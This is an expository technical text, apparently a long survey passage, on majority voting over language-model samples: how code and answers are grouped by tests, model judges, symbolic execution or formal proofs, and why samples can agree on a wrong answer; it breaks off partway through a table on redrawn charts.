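With both extra lists, the clusters are exactly those of a faithful check, and a wrong program wins with agreement 0.4. The four programs in its cluster behave identically, so no further test can split them. Better tests don't correct the answer here, but they are still useful because a user has more reason to doubt an answer with agreement 0.4 than one with 0.9.

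The last two rows show that adding a valid test can make the vote less accurate. With only the even-length list added, the programs that don't sort fall into the same cluster as the correct ones, giving it two extra votes, and that cluster wins. Adding the unsorted list as well removes those votes.

Something similar seems to limit voting on real samples. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 5 to 50 for one Gemini model on HumanEval+, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 97.0%, and all of the gain came by 30 inputs. The average number of clusters per task kept rising, from 1.20 with 5 inputs to 1.43 with 50, but the splits after 30 inputs did not help voting select more correct programs. Across all models and both benchmarks, voting passed over an available correct program in 119 cases. In those cases, the largest cluster held only about 26 of the 50 samples on average, and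 the model's single most likely response was correct in 88. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the correct behaviour was not the most common one.

### A convergence proof and its gaps

CoSPlay includes a proof that, with enough random inputs and samples, the largest cluster will be the correct one. The method first keeps only the programs that pass the most model-written tests, then compares their outputs on $R$ random valid inputs. The proof makes two main assumptions about the remaining programs:

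- A positive share $\alpha$ of them is correct.
- For some $\beta < 1$, no incorrect program returns any single value on more than a fraction $\beta$ of inputs.

All correct programs have the same output signature, so it has probability at least $\alpha$. An incorrect program must return a specified value on each of $R$ inputs to produce any particular wrong signature, so that signature has probability at most $(1-\alpha)\beta^R$. This bound shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows, so the correct signature eventually becomes the most likely. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.9$, nine inputs would seem to be enough.

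The median functions are a counterexample. The four programs that don't average return many different values on random lists, so they satisfy the second assumption. But all the programs run on the *same* lists, so these four have identical signatures however many lists there are. The proof treats their shared signature as fixed in advance, but it changes with the inputs. Its share stays at 0.4, above the correct programs' 0.3, instead of shrinking to zero. To rule this out, the proof would have to assume that correct programs outnumber each kind of wrong program, which is nearly what it is trying to show.

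The second assumption limits how often an incorrect program repeats one value, but not how often it is right, so it allows programs with rare edge-case bugs. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs can satisfy the assumption and still have the correct signature on 50 inputs 95% of the time. The proof doesn't count these programs in its lower bound of $\alpha$ on the probability of the correct signature. The bound is still enough to show that the correct signature wins, but the winning cluster includes these programs. Suppose 30% of the programs are correct and 50% share a bug of this kind. The correct signature will probably win with agreement of about 0.8, but only three in eight programs in its cluster will be correct.

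The filtering step makes this more likely, because the incorrect programs that survive it are often those whose bugs the earlier tests missed. The full CoSPlay procedure, which also repairs programs and replaces tests, still raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 22.1% to 33.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the clustering step will choose a correct program.

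### Hidden-only errors

A program has a *hidden-only error* if it gives the right output on every test available during selection but fails a test reserved for grading. *Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026) separates these errors from those the available tests can reveal. Its experiment used 64 small Python tasks, each with eight public tests for selection and 16 hidden tests for grading.

A program with an error that only the hidden tests reveal has the same signature on the public tests as a correct program. Any voting rule, exact or soft, that uses only these signatures must therefore treat the two programs alike. As Song points out, adding more comparisons between the same signatures cannot help distinguish them, but adding tests may.

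Errors that only the hidden tests caught did little damage in that experiment. For all four models, choosing the candidate that passed the most public tests found a correct program whenever there was one. But the tasks were simple, such as adding up the digits of a number or finding a greatest common divisor.

Even tests written by experts miss bugs in solutions to harder problems. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 human submissions accepted by the programming-contest site AtCoder. They gave a coding agent only the problem statement and one correct solution, and asked it to write tests that would expose faulty programs. Its tests found bugs in 589 of the submissions (2.9%), and five agents together found bugs in 906. A vote based on the official tests would have put these programs in the same clusters as correct ones.

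The expected outputs came from agreement among eight accepted solutions, with further review of disputed cases. A separate validator checked whether each input met the problem's constraints. The researchers discarded another 1,094 submissions because every input that seemed to expose a bug in them was invalid. In a vote, those inputs could have wrongly separated equivalent programs.

### Blind spots in model-written inputs

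A deployed system usually has no expert-written tests, so a language model has to write the inputs. Models tend to leave out unusual cases. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Among the tests that ran, coverage of true/false arguments averaged more than 93%. But where the relevant cases applied, the tests covered empty arguments only 38.8% of the time, null arguments (a missing value) 34.8% and negative arguments 23.8%. Programmers often forget the same cases, so two sampled programs may well differ on these inputs.

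In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how many faulty programs a model's test inputs could expose. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote up to five tests for each of 142 programming tasks, without seeing any code. Even with correct expected outputs, its inputs could separate only 24% of the faulty programs from correct ones. About three quarters of the faulty programs would therefore have joined the correct cluster on these inputs. A stronger model or a larger set of inputs would probably expose more of them.

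Training a model to write accurate tests can make its test inputs less useful, because the model can get more expected outputs right by choosing easier inputs. When Liang and colleagues rewarded the model for valid tests with correct expected outputs, but not for exposing faulty programs, the share of fully correct tests rose from 29% to 47%. The share of faulty programs that its inputs could expose fell from 24% to 22%.

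CoSPlay faces the same trade-off when it builds its initial tests. It has the model solve each input several times and keeps the input only if most of the outputs agree. The paper acknowledges that this can discard inputs that target likely bugs, because their outputs are harder to work out. Voting on output signatures doesn't need expected outputs, so it can keep those inputs.

There is a further risk when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. In Konstantinou (2026), *On the risk of coding before testing*, tests written after faulty code often repeated its faults and detected fewer errors than independently written tests. Ma and colleagues also found that models' solutions passed the models' own tests much more easily than they passed official AtCoder tests. Part of the problem is wrong expected outputs, which don't affect output signatures. But a model that writes a median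 function that doesn't handle even-length lists may also leave them out of its test inputs.

Model-written inputs can still be much better than the alternatives. When Jiang and colleagues compared sources of inputs for one Gemini model's programs, exact clustering solved these shares of 142 HumanEval+ tasks:

| Source of inputs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples of each | 97.2% |
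| Model writes inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random values of the right type | 89.4% |
| Examples in the task description | 86.6% |

The AtCoder audit also found that random tests were weaker than the agents' tests. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, each agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests in catching logic bugs. Random tests, limited to the same number of inputs, fell 10.9 points short.

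### Inputs borrowed from a benchmark

Some studies avoid these problems by voting on the benchmark's own test inputs. These inputs are usually valid and often chosen to catch common mistakes, but a deployed system can't use them, so the results may overstate how well it would work. If the same inputs also grade the winning program, as in Launer and colleagues' tests of Functional Majority Voting, no error can appear only on hidden inputs.

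The benchmark's tests may also pass incorrect programs. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) separates voting from grading more carefully. It compares one program from each of four models on an average of 24.5 inputs per task from HumanEval+'s testing code, then grades the consensus program on held-out tests. All four programs agreed on 147 of the 164 tasks, and the consensus program was correct on 95.2% of those, compared with 52.9% of the other 17.

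These percentages imply 15 wrong consensus programs, seven of them on tasks where all four models agreed. The agreement on such a task was spurious if the four programs give different outputs on the held-out tests, but it may be a real shared error if they all fail in the same way. With weaker inputs, the models would probably agree on more tasks, and a smaller share of the unanimous programs would be correct.

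### Finding inputs that separate programs

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare differences between programs, so several methods search for inputs that reveal them. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and keeps those that produce new behaviour. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) fuzzes one reference solution, then runs every candidate on the inputs it collects. Inputs chosen to explore one program may miss a special case that only another program handles.

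*BACE* (2026) looks for differences between candidates in the same cluster. When two candidates have behaved identically so far, it gives a language model both programs and the tests they pass, and the model writes a script that generates inputs likely to separate them. If the programs produce different outputs for the same input, the method adds two tests, one for each output. At least one of these tests must be wrong, so the method has to weigh them against its other evidence.

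Other work uses a model to test one program at a time. *CodeHacker* (2026) searches for valid inputs that break programs which passed a weaker set of tests, and *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) measures how often a model can expose a given faulty program with a single input. Both tasks start from a program already known to be faulty, whereas a voting system doesn't know which of its candidates are faulty. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) describes an earlier method that combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, which reasons about many inputs at once. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic methods to form the clusters.

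A system can detect some poor inputs without knowing any correct outputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measures the share of inputs on which at least one program runs without crashing, the share that are not duplicates, and how often programs crash overall. These measures can detect wasted tests, but not cases the tests leave out. Ten different sorted lists of odd length would get perfect scores on the first two measures, and the only crashes would come from the one broken median function.

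Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, can also be high when the tests are weak. A median function that never averages the two middle values of an even-length list may have only one line in its body, and any non-empty list will run it. Coverage doesn't reveal the bug because the missing case has no code to run.

Chan and Cotterell choose the input expected to give the most information about which program is right. For deterministic programs, this is the input whose outputs have the highest entropy, with each program weighted by its estimated probability. If the ten median programs have equal weight, a sorted list of odd length splits them 9–1, which gives little information. The unsorted even-length list [10, 1, 2, 3] splits them 4–3–2–1. The correct programs return 2.5, those that don't average return 3, and those that don't sort return 1.5. This one list separates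 all the programs that the two extra lists separated in combination.

Their method then asks a user, or another trusted source, for the correct output. Once the user answers 2.5, only the three correct programs remain. That one answer corrects the wrong plurality, whereas more tests could only expose it. On CodeARC, a benchmark for inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that used only the language model, and in most settings it needed fewer examples. However, someone has to know the correct output, which is easy to work out for the median of four numbers but may be hard for a complex scheduling program.

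## Comparing programs without relying on tests

Even a large set of tests can miss a rare difference between two programs, and some programs can't be run. A database query may need private data, and a script may need a library that the sandbox doesn't have. Other checks compare the code itself. A language model can judge whether two programs are equivalent, a solver can search for an input on which their outputs differ, or a formal tool can try to prove that no such input exists.

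### Replacing entailment with a code judge

*Functional Entropy* tested whether the entailment model that semantic entropy uses for ordinary sentences also works on programs. Five models from Google and OpenAI each wrote 11 programs for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. On Python and SQL, the entailment check put all 11 programs in one cluster for more than 80% of problems, which makes the entropy zero whether the code is right or wrong.

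The paper's replacement is a prompt that shows two programs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asks whether they are functionally equivalent. The method compares each program with only the first member of each existing cluster, then computes entropy from the clusters' shares. The table shows how well the resulting confidence ranked correct programs above incorrect ones. (The entailment column also covers a score based on the number of clusters.)

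| Language | AUROC with entailment | AUROC of entropy with the code judge |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Both columns use the same entropy formula, so the gain comes from the equivalence check. The entailment model detected some differences between programs. Its estimated probability that two programs don't contradict each other reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on Python when used directly as a score. Most of that information was lost when the method converted the model's output into a yes-or-no verdict.

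To validate the code judge, the researchers ran the programs and measured *cluster purity*, the share of clusters with two or more programs in which every program gives the same result. Purity was between 93.1% and 96.7% for Python and SQL, so the judge rarely grouped programs that gave different results on the tests.

Purity cannot detect false splits. Suppose ten programs are equivalent, but the judge sorts them into five pairs. The programs in each pair give the same outputs, so purity is 100%, but agreement falls from 1 to 0.2. Comparing outputs across clusters would reveal possible false splits but couldn't confirm them. Purity also misses any false merge that the tests don't expose. The SQL figures are weaker still, since they are based only on whether queries pass or fail, and two wrong queries can fail for different reasons.

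The researchers estimated false splits separately. For Python programs with identical outputs, they found the judge's cluster that held the most of them and counted the programs outside it as wrongly separated. The rate was 10.3% for programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9% for those from GPT-4o-mini. For SQL, they treated all correct queries as equivalent, and the rates were 45.1% and 42.4%. These are upper bounds because some of the separated programs may not be equivalent.

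*Functional Entropy* treats false splits as the safer error because they lower confidence. That is reasonable for scoring one program chosen in advance, which is the paper's purpose, but in a vote a false split can make a wrong program win.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its errors. For Python and Java, the prompt treats programs as equivalent despite "minor variations in edge case handling." This can prevent false splits over invalid inputs, such as the empty string in the vowel-counting task, but it also makes the judge more likely to miss bugs on rare valid inputs. The judge gets the two programs without the task description, and the code alone often doesn't show which inputs are valid. The stricter SQL prompt requires the same result on every valid database, which may partly explain the higher rate of splits.

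### How often model judges are wrong

Samples from one model often resemble each other, which may make them easier to compare than programs by different people. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested nine models on human solutions to 500 contest problems. They treated two solutions that passed all the tests as equivalent, and a passing and a failing solution as different. Here are the results for four of the judges when both programs were in the same language:

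| Judge | Equivalent pairs recognised | Different pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30–53% | 52–76% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2–3% |

Mistral-7B would put almost every program in one cluster, much as the entailment model did, while GPT-OSS-20B would mostly make false splits. Because the direction of error depends on the model, both kinds of error should be measured for any judge. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. On an equal mix of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, Mistral-7B would score about 50%, the same as guessing, even though it gives nearly the same verdict every time.

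o4-mini rejected more equivalent pairs and accepted more different ones as problems got harder. On the easiest problems, it accepted 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of different pairs. On the hardest, it accepted 54.2% of equivalent pairs and 33.3% of different pairs. A verdict of "equivalent" is therefore strong evidence on easy problems but weak evidence on hard ones, where samples are more likely to disagree. The researchers also repeated 900 comparisons three times, and 18% of the comparisons gave inconsistent verdicts.

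The researchers examined 81 pairs that o4-mini got wrong in at least two of the three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of these. Often the model recognised the algorithm but missed a detail, such as a loop in which only one of the programs divides out the factors it has already found. Seventeen pairs had faulty labels. Four of those had a counterexample that the contest tests had missed, and the other 13 came from problems with several correct outputs.

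None of the pairs in this audit contains two failing programs, so the audit doesn't show how well a judge can distinguish two wrong programs that behave differently. Voting requires this distinction so that votes for unrelated mistakes aren't counted together.

Judges also rely partly on how similar the code looks. In *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the best of 17 models, o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of pairs overall. When a compiler had heavily restructured programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the different ones. But when the researchers created a bug by deleting one synchronisation step from a program in a pair it had judged correctly, o3-mini still called the pair equivalent.

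On very simple code, judges can do much better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used small functions with so few possible inputs that a program could check every one. The judges were asked which of two implementations was correct on more inputs, and they called all 96 equivalent pairs ties in either order. The functions came from only eight templates, so this result may not extend to longer programs.

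Newer models still make both errors. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar notation. Every model recognised at least 66% of the pairs as equivalent. Because all the pairs were equivalent, the only possible errors on this task were false splits. But when the models checked individual claims about fragments of the programs, they accepted 27 of the 411 that a solver had refuted.

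### Letting the model choose the consensus answer

A model can also pick the consensus answer without judging pairs. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues put all the responses, usually eight, into one prompt and ask the model to choose the one most consistent with the rest. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this method solved 45.5% of the database questions in BIRD, compared with 45.6% for voting on query results and 42.4% for a single response generated by always choosing the most likely next token. On a set of Python tasks from data-science notebooks, it scored 30.1%, while voting on execution results scored 29.8% with exact matching and 30.3% with looser matching.

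Universal Self-Consistency matched execution on these tasks without running any code. But it produces no clusters and so gives no agreement score, which means a user can't tell whether eight samples or three agreed with the chosen program. The model may not be taking a plurality vote, either. In one example, every response gave a different list of names, and the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the other responses. This way of choosing is closer to the partial credit in Functional Majority Voting than to exact clustering.

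The method also depends on the model's ability to keep track of many responses. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when the number of responses rose from eight to 16, and the model's choices matched an ordinary vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that long prompts and imperfect counting may be responsible. They found that shuffling the responses made little difference, but *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) reports signs that GPT-4o-mini's choices depend on the responses' position. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) also objects to the delay of processing another long prompt.

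The lack of clusters is a particular problem when a method needs to know which other responses agree with the winner. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) used Universal Self-Consistency to assign rewards during training, but rewarded only responses that exactly matched the chosen one. Equivalent responses in different words received no reward, which reintroduced the false splits of string matching.

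### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol, such as x, in place of an actual input. When the program reaches a branch, it follows each possible path and records the condition for taking it. Suppose two programs double a whole number x, but one returns 0 when x is 48,213. Random tests would almost never try that number. Symbolic execution finds the branch in the code, and a solver can then confirm that the outputs differ for that input.

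Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used a Python tool called CrossHair to cluster five programs per problem. CrossHair compares every pair of valid programs, with limits of five seconds per path and ten seconds per pair. If it finds no counterexample in that time, the method puts the two programs in the same cluster.

This rule makes false merges the main risk. A program that loops over a list has a separate path for each possible length, so the tool can explore only some paths. Two programs that differ only on long lists may end up in the same cluster. The tool can also cause a false split if it finds a counterexample that isn't a valid input for the task.

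The algorithm also groups any programs connected by a chain of matches, which can spread false merges. Suppose CrossHair finds an input that separates program A from program C, but runs out of time comparing either of them with program B. The algorithm then merges A and C despite the counterexample. A single program that is hard to analyse could therefore join all five programs into one cluster and make the model look certain.

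Even so, the clusters were informative. For GPT-3.5 on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56, compared with −0.04 for the original method designed for ordinary language. Weighting every program equally, instead of by the model's probabilities, gave −0.51. The correlation was about as strong on harder problems but weaker for a smaller model, CodeGen, at −0.24 and −0.31.

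Sharma and David's uncertainty score differs from ordinary entropy because it adds up $-\log p_c$ over the clusters without multiplying each term by $p_c$. In one of their examples, three clusters have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Entropy is close to zero because one cluster has nearly all the probability, but their score is about 7.4. Small clusters therefore count heavily, and one false merge or split can change the score a lot.

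They also used the score to decide when to withhold an answer. It identified whether a program passed at least 90% of the tests with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 36.5% using the model's own probabilities. The reported false-positive rate of 0.01% is probably a mistake for 1%. The benchmark has 831 problems, so even one error would be 0.12%, and the other percentages in the same row leave about 1% for false positives.

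### Proving that hardware designs are equivalent

Proving equivalence is more practical for digital circuits than for general programs. A circuit has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of states and equivalence is decidable in principle. Because a circuit's output can depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one, *sequential equivalence checking* tries to prove that two designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs.

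NoTB, the method of Alvanaki and colleagues, uses a commercial tool called JasperGold for these proofs. The tool can prove two designs equivalent, find them different or reach no conclusion. NoTB links two designs only if the tool proves them equivalent, so they remain unlinked if the tool reaches no conclusion or their connections are incompatible.

The main risk is therefore false splits, the opposite of the risk with CrossHair's time limit. A proof over every input sequence also covers sequences that the specification may rule out. If two correct designs differ only on such a sequence, the tool will treat them as different unless someone configures it to ignore that sequence.

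NoTB measures confidence by the number of model families in the largest cluster, not by the cluster's share of the samples. Four models from different families each write up to five designs, and a user chooses how many families must agree before accepting a cluster. The researchers began with 78 tasks and excluded eight, mostly because of compilation problems. On the other 70, the thresholds gave these results:

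| Families required | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 27% |
| At least 3 | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
| At least 2 | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

The strictest threshold is accurate but accepts only 18 of the 44 tasks on which the largest cluster was correct. The rest would go on to ordinary testing. Increasing the number of designs per model from one to five raised coverage at this threshold from 14% to 27%, and precision stayed above 93%.

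When all four families must agree, formal proof is clearly better than the weakest of the model-written tests described earlier, which had 43% precision. Its advantage over the best tests, which had 84% precision, is less certain because its own precision was measured on 19 accepted tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 99%. The single error at the strictest threshold occurred because the designs in the cluster were all wrong in the same way. JasperGold had proved them equivalent, so no accurate equivalence check could have separated them.

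For other kinds of program, a language model could write the proof and a separate tool could check it. In the format that Wang and colleagues designed, the model divides both programs into matching fragments and states what must hold before and after each one. A solver checks each claim, and another checker confirms that the claims fit together. The model can leave a step unproved if it marks the step as an assumption to be checked later.

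Checking the proof exposes errors that a correct verdict can hide. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a fractal-drawing program equivalent, but its explanation assumed two variables matched at a point where they could differ. In the structured format, it supplied a valid proof. Across the five models, the checker accepted 56.4% of proofs without feedback and 80% after the models used its feedback to revise them. The two strongest models exceeded 97% with feedback. A vote that merged programs only after such a proof would err mainly by false splits, as NoTB does. So far, the format has results only for two small languages.

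### Cost, coverage and direction of error

The checks differ most in what they do when they can't settle a comparison:

| Check | Works on | When it can't settle a comparison | Main error | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Any code the model can read | Still gives a verdict | Depends on the model and prompt | 0.2 to 1 cent to compare 11 Python programs from GPT-4o |
| Symbolic execution | Python, within limits on time and depth | Merges the programs | False merges | Up to 10 seconds per pair |
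| Sequential equivalence checking | Hardware designs | Keeps the designs apart | False splits | Median of 16 minutes for up to 20 designs, plus a software licence |

A model judge is the easiest method to add. For GPT-4o's Python programs, generating ten extra samples cost 3.6 cents per problem, several times more than comparing them. The solver-based methods take much longer as the number of pairs grows. CrossHair needs at most 100 seconds to compare the ten pairs formed by five programs, but could take 3.4 hours to compare the 1,225 pairs formed by fifty programs if it runs them one after another. NoTB skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones, but still made 13,133 across its tasks.

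A tool that can return "no conclusion" could report a range for agreement instead of a single number. Suppose it proves that ten programs fall into groups of five, three and two equivalent programs. It also finds inputs that separate the group of two from the others, but can't determine whether the groups of five and three are equivalent to each other. If the proofs are sound and the separating inputs are valid, the true agreement is 0.8 if those two groups are equivalent and 0.5 if they aren't.

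Model judges don't provide such bounds, but execution can catch some of their mistakes. *Functional Entropy* suggests using a judge to propose the clusters, then generated tests to check the doubtful verdicts. The tests could expose false merges, but confirming a false split would still take a proof that the programs are equivalent.

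## Why samples can agree on a wrong answer even when the check is right

A language model asked three times for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" every time. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this example to show how agreement can mislead. The capital is Canberra, but the equivalence check is right that the three answers are the same. This is a *wrong consensus*, meaning real agreement on an incorrect answer under a faithful check. The error comes from the model, unlike in spurious agreement, where the check is at fault.

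### Refining the check to find the cause

Both problems can produce a large cluster around a wrong answer, with the same agreement score. You can tell them apart by refining the check to detect more real differences and seeing whether the cluster remains. In mathematics, this might mean comparing whole numbers exactly instead of within a tolerance. For programs, it means adding valid test inputs or trying to prove the programs equivalent.

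Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 12,002, and ten samples give 12,000 five times, 12,001 three times and 9,000 twice. A check with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ groups the first eight and reports agreement of 0.8. Exact comparison reports 0.5, removing the spurious 0.3 that came from treating 12,000 and 12,001 as the same answer. The five samples that answered 12,000 still form a wrong consensus, and no valid check can split them because their answers are identical. Similarly, better tests lowered agreement among the ten median functions but left four programs with the same bug.

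The refinement must not split equivalent answers, for example by using invalid test inputs, because false splits can make real agreement look spurious. Correct and incorrect clusters can both survive the refinement, so survival doesn't show whether an answer is right. Even formal proof could not expose the error shared by one cluster of Alvanaki and colleagues' hardware designs. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the vote, such as a test with a known output.

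### Why more samples strengthen a wrong vote

Researchers call errors *correlated* when wrong samples tend to be wrong in the same way. This can happen even though one response doesn't influence the next, because all the samples come from the same distribution. If that distribution favours a particular wrong answer, most of the samples will share it.

Take a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, and suppose it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time:

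| Samples in the vote | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

Agreement meanwhile settles near 0.6. Extra samples only remove the chance of getting the right answer by luck.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The share was 56.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. For example, voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a question where 20% of samples are correct and a wrong answer leads, but it can raise accuracy by 60 points where the correct answer leads with 40%.

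These are small models, and Llama was barely better than guessing. Larger models make fewer errors, but *Too Consistent to Detect* finds that the decline is mostly in errors that vary between samples. Errors that repeat across samples stay about as common or become more common, so a growing share of the remaining errors has high agreement. Bahuguna cites similar results from Zhang and colleagues for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers varied the input without changing its meaning, 60% of the errors had agreement of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

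The model's own probabilities may not help settle a disagreement either. In a further experiment with Qwen, Bahuguna found that in the typical sample that disagreed with the most common answer, the model still favored its chosen letter over the next option by at least 780 million to one. Its reasoning has apparently committed it to an answer by the time it writes the letter.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

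When one model favors a wrong answer, polling several models helps only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two wrong models chose among those options at random, they would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, especially when both were accurate overall or came from the same developer.

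*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

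Different models can still provide some useful evidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* finds that the errors a model repeats often differ from those of other models, and that adding information from a second model's internal state helps detect more of them. Two models can share far more errors than chance predicts and still disagree in many cases where one is wrong.

Some apparent cases of wrong consensus come from errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option. Such cases were rare, but near-unanimous agreement on a "wrong" answer is a good reason to check the key first.

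### How often high agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement within single models on a larger scale. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science class collected 265,000 responses from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family as coursework. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which is four-option multiple choice, and AIME, which is open-ended.

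| Model | GPQA: mean agreement | GPQA: vote correct | GPQA: vote wrong when agreement is at least 0.8 | AIME: mean agreement | AIME: vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 0.39 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% | 0.46 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 28% | 0.61 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% | 0.46 | 17% |

On GPQA, samples from the full GPT-4.1 model agreed with each other most, but the model was no more accurate than mini. Agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, and a system that automatically accepted those answers would have been wrong on 48% of them (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

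Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One likely reason is that AIME allows many more wrong answers, while GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so even unrelated mistakes will often coincide.

Many of the confident errors did not depend on one participant's prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it. But some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across orders only 56% of the time, and mini's only 35%. Comparing letters correctly identifies matching answers when the order is fixed, so refining the check would not have revealed the effect of order.

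The 48% figure may not apply to current models in general, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, the participants asked it to answer without written reasoning, and a few of the GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled. A smaller test suggests that the pattern is not limited to one company's models. On 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94, but its vote was correct on only 58% of questions, compared with 63% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When agreement was at least 0.8, Opus's vote was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet's 20%.

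### How much a fixed preference explains

Samples might agree on a wrong answer simply because the model has a fixed preference for it on that question. Or there might be some further dependence among the samples. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* uses Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement the first explanation covers:

1. Take a run of 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong.
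2. Estimate from the *other* runs on that question how often the model gives each answer.
3. Simulate new runs by drawing answers independently at those rates, and keep the runs in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average in the real ones.

For the GPT-4.1 family, average agreement in the simulated runs was 0.81 to 0.93 times that in the real runs on GPQA, and 0.59 to 0.78 times on AIME. A cruder simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly over the options gave ratios of only 0.34 to 0.55. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to particular questions.

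The gap that remains on AIME may come from how the class collected the data. All 50 samples in a run shared one participant's prompt, while the estimated preferences came from other participants' prompts. Letting preferences vary between runs in the simulation more than closed the gap. The researchers also sampled five open-weight models with one fixed prompt per benchmark, and the ratio was 1.00 to 1.06 in all ten model-benchmark pairs. They cannot rule out a real difference between the model families, because they had only classroom data for GPT-4.1 and only controlled data for the others. They also compared AIME answers as strings, so false splits could have affected the measured agreement.

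If samples from one prompt behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution that favors a wrong answer, drawing more of them won't correct the consensus. Presenting the question differently might, because that may change the distribution.

### Changing the presentation but not the question

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, tested this with questions about charts. A program can redraw a chart from the same data in a different style without changing the correct answer, whereas rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. They rendered each chart in eight styles, varying details such as the colours and the plotting library, and asked a vision-language model the same question about each version. For comparison, they took eight random samples from the model for one version of the chart.

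| Model | Vote over eight samples of one chart | Vote over eight redrawn charts |
|---|---|---|
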